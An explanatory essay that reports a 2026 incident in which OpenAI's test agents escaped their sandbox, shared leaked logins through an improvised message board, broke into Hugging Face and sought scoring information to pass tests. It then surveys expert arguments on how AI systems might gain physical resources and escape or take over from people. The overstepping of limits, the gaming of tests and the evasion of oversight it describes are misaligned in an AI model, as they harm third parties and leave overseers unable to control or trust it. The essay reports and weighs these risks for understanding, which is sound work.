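In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were taking security tests, including ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment that it meant to be isolated from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent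 and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, without its usual safeguards.

The behaviour began in May, in ordinary training tasks. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it could not open them without internet access. It tried to get access and failed. A few days later, another agent lacked a file about proteins and left a note in a shared storage system asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the storage system became an unplanned message board.

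OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared system. Investigators then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

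The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tests. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the company's systems, using security flaws and login details that people had accidentally made public. They ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes, downloaded four private collections of code and read some internal data. They also used an application that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal, and an account at another company for storage.

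Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, after a separate alarm, that files its agents had stored contained Hugging Face logins, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) calls this the most striking detail. The discovery came 73 days after the spreadsheet task. OpenAI blocked the test, reported by 23 July that it had shut down the research models, and stopped all training of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still in use and shut that down too.

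### How the agents cooperated

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. In the office tests described earlier, models took forbidden or unneeded shortcuts in only a few per cent of tasks. The two rates are not comparable, partly because the 700 agents did not decide independently. After one posted a working login, the others only had to use it.

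Sharing also changes the arithmetic of plans with many steps. Suppose that a plan has ten steps and that an agent has only a 1% chance of working out any one of them. An agent working alone would complete the plan with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If 1,200 agents try each step independently and share whatever works, the probability that at least one of them solves a given step is

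1 − 0.99^1,200 ≈ 99.9994%,

and the group will almost certainly complete all ten. Real agents would gain less, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places.

Shared resources can also outlast the agents that obtained them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the shared system. An agent on a short task has little reason to stockpile resources for itself, but later agents may benefit from what it leaves behind.

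### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI says the agents were searching for models, data and solutions that would help with the tests, and Fortune (2026) likewise reports that they were looking for answers. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. On either account, they wanted information that would help them score well. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. This caution is not very reassuring, because an agent pursuing a narrow goal can still do a lot of damage to others.

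Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to limit their analysis to 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore covers the attack but not May and June, when the agents first learned to use the board. Those earlier weeks matter because OpenAI had trained the research model while the board and the unintended internet access were available. If agents that used them completed more tasks, training would have rewarded that use.

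### Faulty set-up or resource-seeking

Many security specialists regard the incident mainly as a failure of OpenAI's controls. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had told the agents to break into computers, removed some of their safeguards and given them all the same login to a shared system. Some training tasks were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

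But faulty controls better explain why the agents succeeded than why they tried. Nobody had asked them to get internet access or Hugging Face logins. The agent with the spreadsheet, the agent that needed a protein file and the agents in the security tests had different tasks, but all looked for help or access outside the limits OpenAI had set. The first two were not taking a hacking test, so the instruction to attack computers can't explain what they did. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, in which different goals lead to the same intermediate goal. The agents also started looking for a way out again as soon as OpenAI had repaired the first weaknesses.

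CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. This description is fair, because a test of ability is useless if the agents find other ways to pass it.

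The incident is weaker evidence about agents in other circumstances. All the tasks came from one developer, so a shared quirk of training could explain why they led to similar behaviour. The main model's training had also favoured persistence and teamwork, traits that most products might have to a lesser degree. Failure had little consequence for the agents, since a failed attempt used only a little computing time that OpenAI was paying for. The run continued even after the alarm on 27 June. An agent that expected people to notice and switch it off might have behaved differently or tried harder to hide.

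These two incidents show that unauthorised use of resources happens outside tests designed to provoke it, but they are not enough to estimate how common it is. The public knows about ROME because a firewall raised an alarm and the developers chose to publish, and about OpenAI's agents because they attacked a company that noticed. Quieter cases could have gone undetected, and developers have little reason to report a training run in which nothing happened.

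None of these agents obtained for itself the computing power it needed to keep running. Luna's sales did not cover the cost of its model, ROME ran on its developers' servers, and OpenAI could stop its agents by shutting down their workloads. The agents at Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but to run a large language model there, they would have needed its weights (the files of learned numbers that make up the model) and enough suitable processors. An agent that had both, or earned enough to rent them, would be much harder to stop.

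## Expert arguments: whether digital abilities would bring physical resources

Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, depends on a company for its premises and staff. Experts disagree about whether a more capable system could get these without a sponsor, and whether it could then control power stations, factories and laboratories. No AI system has done this, so the experts argue from analogies, estimates of computing power and the history of earlier technologies.

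### From the internet to the physical world

Yudkowsky and Soares think an internet connection would be enough for an AI to obtain physical resources. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* they compare an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. A boss in prison can still pay, persuade or threaten people outside to act for him. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI can win support without trying. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back.

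A crime boss, however, usually has money, loyal subordinates and a reputation before his arrest, while a new AI system starts without them. The GPT-4o protest is better evidence, but for the narrower claim that people who like an AI system may help keep it switched on, which it needs before it can do anything else. The users asked a company to keep a model running and gave the model nothing of its own.

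Yudkowsky and Soares also think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a better AI could get more work out of the same machines. They expect companies to put AI systems in charge of robots voluntarily, which is plausible, since Luna got its shop from people who wanted to see what it would do. Slower progress in AI would leave more time for robots to become common. Yudkowsky and Soares even suggest that a superintelligence might need no robots, only a few helpers with access to a laboratory. That is much harder to accept, because it assumes that the system could plan the laboratory work with very little trial and error.

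### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower people without superhuman insight. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines systems that can do anything a person can do from a computer. He assumes for the sake of argument that they work together against people. He compares them to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet.

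His estimate of how many there could be relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years,

or 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age, and the copies wouldn't sleep. They would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people on a 40-hour week.

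Karnofsky based both figures on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain to estimate when such a system might appear. He chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for running the system is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training it is ten times her central estimate of the computation available by then. Changing either figure changes the result considerably.

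| Operations for training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give a larger number than his, because the system would arrive later, after a bigger training run. A system that needed unexpectedly little training would give a smaller number, as in the last row, but still more than ten times as many workers as Google employs.

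Recent developments affect some of these assumptions. Developers have found that models solve harder problems if they reason at length before answering, which raises the computation per task. If a task takes ten times as much computation, the workforce is in effect a tenth the size. But more efficient models have reduced the computation needed to run an AI at any given level of ability, so it is unclear whether the estimate should go up or down.

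Karnofsky also assumed that hardware would be available after training. When a reader asked what would happen if a developer had spent its whole budget on training, Karnofsky answered that a successful developer could probably raise at least as much again. AI companies now use a great deal of hardware to serve paying customers, so the processors for many copies exist, but those copies would have to neglect their existing work to pursue a goal of their own.

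Cooperation between copies has become less speculative since OpenAI's agents shared logins during their attack on Hugging Face. Each copy's ability to do a whole remote job is more doubtful. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

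Even 317 million capable copies would not automatically have physical resources. Karnofsky expects them to earn money and to buy or rent more hardware. But if hundreds of millions of new workers offered remote services, the price of those services would fall, while electricity, land and chips would probably become more expensive. People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the copies, but he thinks such a large population would probably find hardware that was safe from shutdown. He calls his examples of how they might do so speculative, and sceptics find this step the least convincing.

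### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability (how well it performs tasks) from its power (how far it can change its environment). Better performance does not necessarily bring more power, because people decide what to connect a system to. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their essay, they expect that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

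Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the law firms that adopt the tool. For the dairy wholesaler, invention might be a model that can plan refrigeration, innovation a product that connects the model to compressors, and diffusion thousands of dairies deciding to install it. Owners, insurers and inspectors can all delay the last stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe a long causal chain between better capabilities and effects on society, and say that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

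But a system might acquire resources before anyone deploys it. ROME used its developers' processors for mining during training, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' servers during a test. Both cases count against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. However, the resources were all digital. Taking over a factory without anyone's consent is much harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for physical resources.

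*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but it didn't pursue goals. The paper also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their division of labour to superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They therefore haven't shown that people would keep control of the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

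Slow diffusion could also end with AI systems running much of the economy. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicts enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, because whoever does so first will gain a great economic and military advantage. If he is right, people might give AI systems control of factories voluntarily.

### How far intelligence goes by itself

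In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people owe most of their power to the society they live in. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. An AI system as clever as Alice would achieve little without other people's knowledge, tools and trade. Even with these, a single mind can add only a limited amount. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

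Rights and position also affect what someone can get from society. An AI system may have no right to own property, its wages may go to its owner, and people may refuse to deal with it because they can't tell what it wants. Grace adds that intelligence brings only modest advantages even to people with full rights. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

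One reply is that people differ too little in ability for such figures to tell us much about AI. Grace answers that in chess the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, comparable to the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 2,000 points weaker can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) ≈ 0.00001

points per game, or about one point in 100,000 games. Large differences in skill can therefore be decisive where nothing else counts, but making money also depends on capital, contacts and trust. A system that started without these would have to earn them, and until it did, its greater intelligence might bring it surprisingly little.

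Karnofsky's estimate answers part of Grace's argument. She says that only an entity on the scale of a society could match a society's achievements, but several hundred million AI copies would be on that scale. She also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating. In her view, much depends on how much thinking AI systems add to the world and how much of it serves their own goals. If 99% of Karnofsky's copies did only the work people gave them, about three million would be left to pursue anything else. AI systems' lack of property rights may matter less than Grace suggests, since a system could influence how people use their property without owning any.

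Grace also suggests that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual, seek resources, own property and sign contracts, yet they haven't taken control of the world from everyone else. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) notes the important difference that a corporation is made of people, so human abilities and values constrain it. Its employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. A misaligned AI would face the same constraint if it relied on human staff, but not if it relied on robots or copies of itself.

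Grace concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### Rivals, defenders and secrecy

Carlsmith argues that a capable AI's success would depend on the strength of its opponents as well as on its own abilities, and that those opponents would probably have much better defences than people had in 2021, including AI of their own. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

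A reader replied to Grace that two AI systems working together would beat a person working with one, because the person would slow things down. She accepts this for fast exchanges but doubts that it applies to large, slow projects such as obtaining a factory, where a few minutes spent consulting a tool hardly matter.

Karnofsky instead replies that having many AI systems in different hands protects people only if some of the systems remain on people's side. If all the systems had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate with one another, they would not keep each other in check. A reader asked why they would cooperate, since even slightly different goals might set them at odds. Karnofsky had no firm answer but thought cooperation reasonably likely if developers trained the systems in very similar ways. The attack on Hugging Face supports this only for agents from a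 single developer.

Physical resources are also harder to hide than digital ones. Carlsmith points out that manufacturing and research can require a lot of conspicuous infrastructure. Suppose that a project needs 50 large purchases and that each has a 2% chance of prompting someone to investigate. If the chances are independent, at least one investigation follows with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

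An investigation would not necessarily stop the project, because the buyers may have a convincing explanation. But trying to acquire a factory would expose an AI system to risks that looking for a password would not.

Carlsmith expects early failures to give people some warning, and he hopes for a cycle in which each incident leads to recalls, new laws and better safeguards. His examples of warnings include systems that break out of contained environments and gain unauthorised access to resources, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. However, he expects more capable systems to be better at judging which attempts people would notice. A long period without incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems were waiting.

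### Chips, power and repairs

An AI system that escaped its developers' control would still depend on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes tracking when this dependence might end. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to repair power lines and buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips.

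In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance below 10% within 20 years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether humanoid robots are limited more by their hardware or their AI. Cotra thinks the AI is probably the main limit, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee stresses the robots' poor hands, short battery life and frequent breakdowns. He also thinks working technology spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years after he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus, the company behind them had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

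Cotra suggests that if robots became good enough and production kept doubling every year, forecasters could extrapolate the trend. Starting at 10,000 robots a year, factories would make

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million

robots in ten years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, so annual doubling would probably not be enough for her ten-year forecast unless each robot replaced several workers. A total of 100 million robots would take between 13 and 14 years, or about nine if production tripled annually.

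Durability matters as much as production. About five million robots would be working in the tenth year if each lasted one year, but only about 100,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it. Lee accepts, though, that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them.

Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on unwritten experience, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that chip production is so valuable that companies will train AI systems on this experience. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, as new employees do. Her argument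 about training is less convincing for the industry's thousands of minor suppliers, because their work is less profitable to automate. In Lee's example, a robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would still have to be there for the other 1%.

People might not stay in charge even if AI systems depended on them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work. Kokotajlo imagines unskilled workers building things with AI coaching them by phone. A system in this position would have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to let them make the decisions. Its dependence would be a much stronger safeguard if it needed tens of millions of workers in many countries rather than a few thousand, because so many people would be hard to command against their will.

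### Carlsmith's probabilities

In 2021, Carlsmith divided the whole argument into six steps, all occurring by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
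| 3. Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building an attractive one that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

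Step 5 is about gaining power on a large scale, although systems that had caused a trillion dollars of damage in step 4 would already have had some success at this. Carlsmith gives step 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and still far from the loss of all human control. Disagreement about this step could change his total tenfold, from 1.3% if its probability were 10% to 12.8% if it were certain.

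In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which steps he had changed. If he changed only step 5, he would have had to raise it from 40% to at least 78%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers for the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. His agreement with Carlsmith is weak evidence because both belong to a small community of researchers. Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

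Multiplying many steps can also push an estimate down. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't get a total above 0.9⁶, or 53%, however strong the evidence. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reviewer named Eli objects that the chain asks how a catastrophe could happen, when one could equally ask what it would take to become safe. If safety required five separate successes, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of achieving them all would be 59%, and the risk would be 41%. Carlsmith checked his result with a shorter chain of three steps, which gave

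65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 5%,

but he admits that he was already used to the first set of numbers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* still treats his argument as a leading version in 2026, and mentions the step to disempowerment as one that critics can challenge separately.

### An international report and a survey

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts think people could lose control of AI systems that learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, though expert views on how likely this is vary widely. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI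 Safety Report 2026*, the report's experts also think current systems lack the abilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

Bengio and colleagues published their work in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack showed that agents could get around some oversight, but OpenAI was still able to shut them down. The conditions that Inside Privacy lists don't include the ability to run a factory, which fits Cotra's view that people could lose control long before AI systems became self-sufficient.

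The best-known survey of AI researchers also doesn't cover how an AI would get from digital to physical resources. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In answer to one question, they gave a median probability of 10% to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% for the same outcomes resulting from future AI advances in general, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. The wording therefore probably affected the answers, and neither figure is a precise measure of what researchers believe.

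### Assumptions behind the disagreement

Some of these experts imagine different systems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence, while Karnofsky imagines a huge workforce of AIs with roughly human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A person could consistently believe both that today's agents are far from commanding factories and that a superintelligence would command them.

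They also disagree about speed. Carlsmith argues that rapid progress would leave people less time to learn from failures and would make a lead of a few months more valuable. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new abilities within about two years of their appearance, because it is lightly regulated and keen to automate its own work. Grace cautions that AI helping to improve AI doesn't by itself imply explosive growth, since such feedback can be slow. Speed also affects how much opposition a system would face, because governments and companies need time to notice a problem and agree on a response.

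Finally, the experts differ about how much an AI's goal would require. Grace imagines very capable systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, roughly within the law. People might buy far too much, but killing everyone would never be the best way to increase sales. The system at the dairy's cold store might reach its goal without any new equipment. If its goal were to run as many copies of itself as possible, it would eventually need chip factories and the mines, power lines and skilled workers that keep them going.
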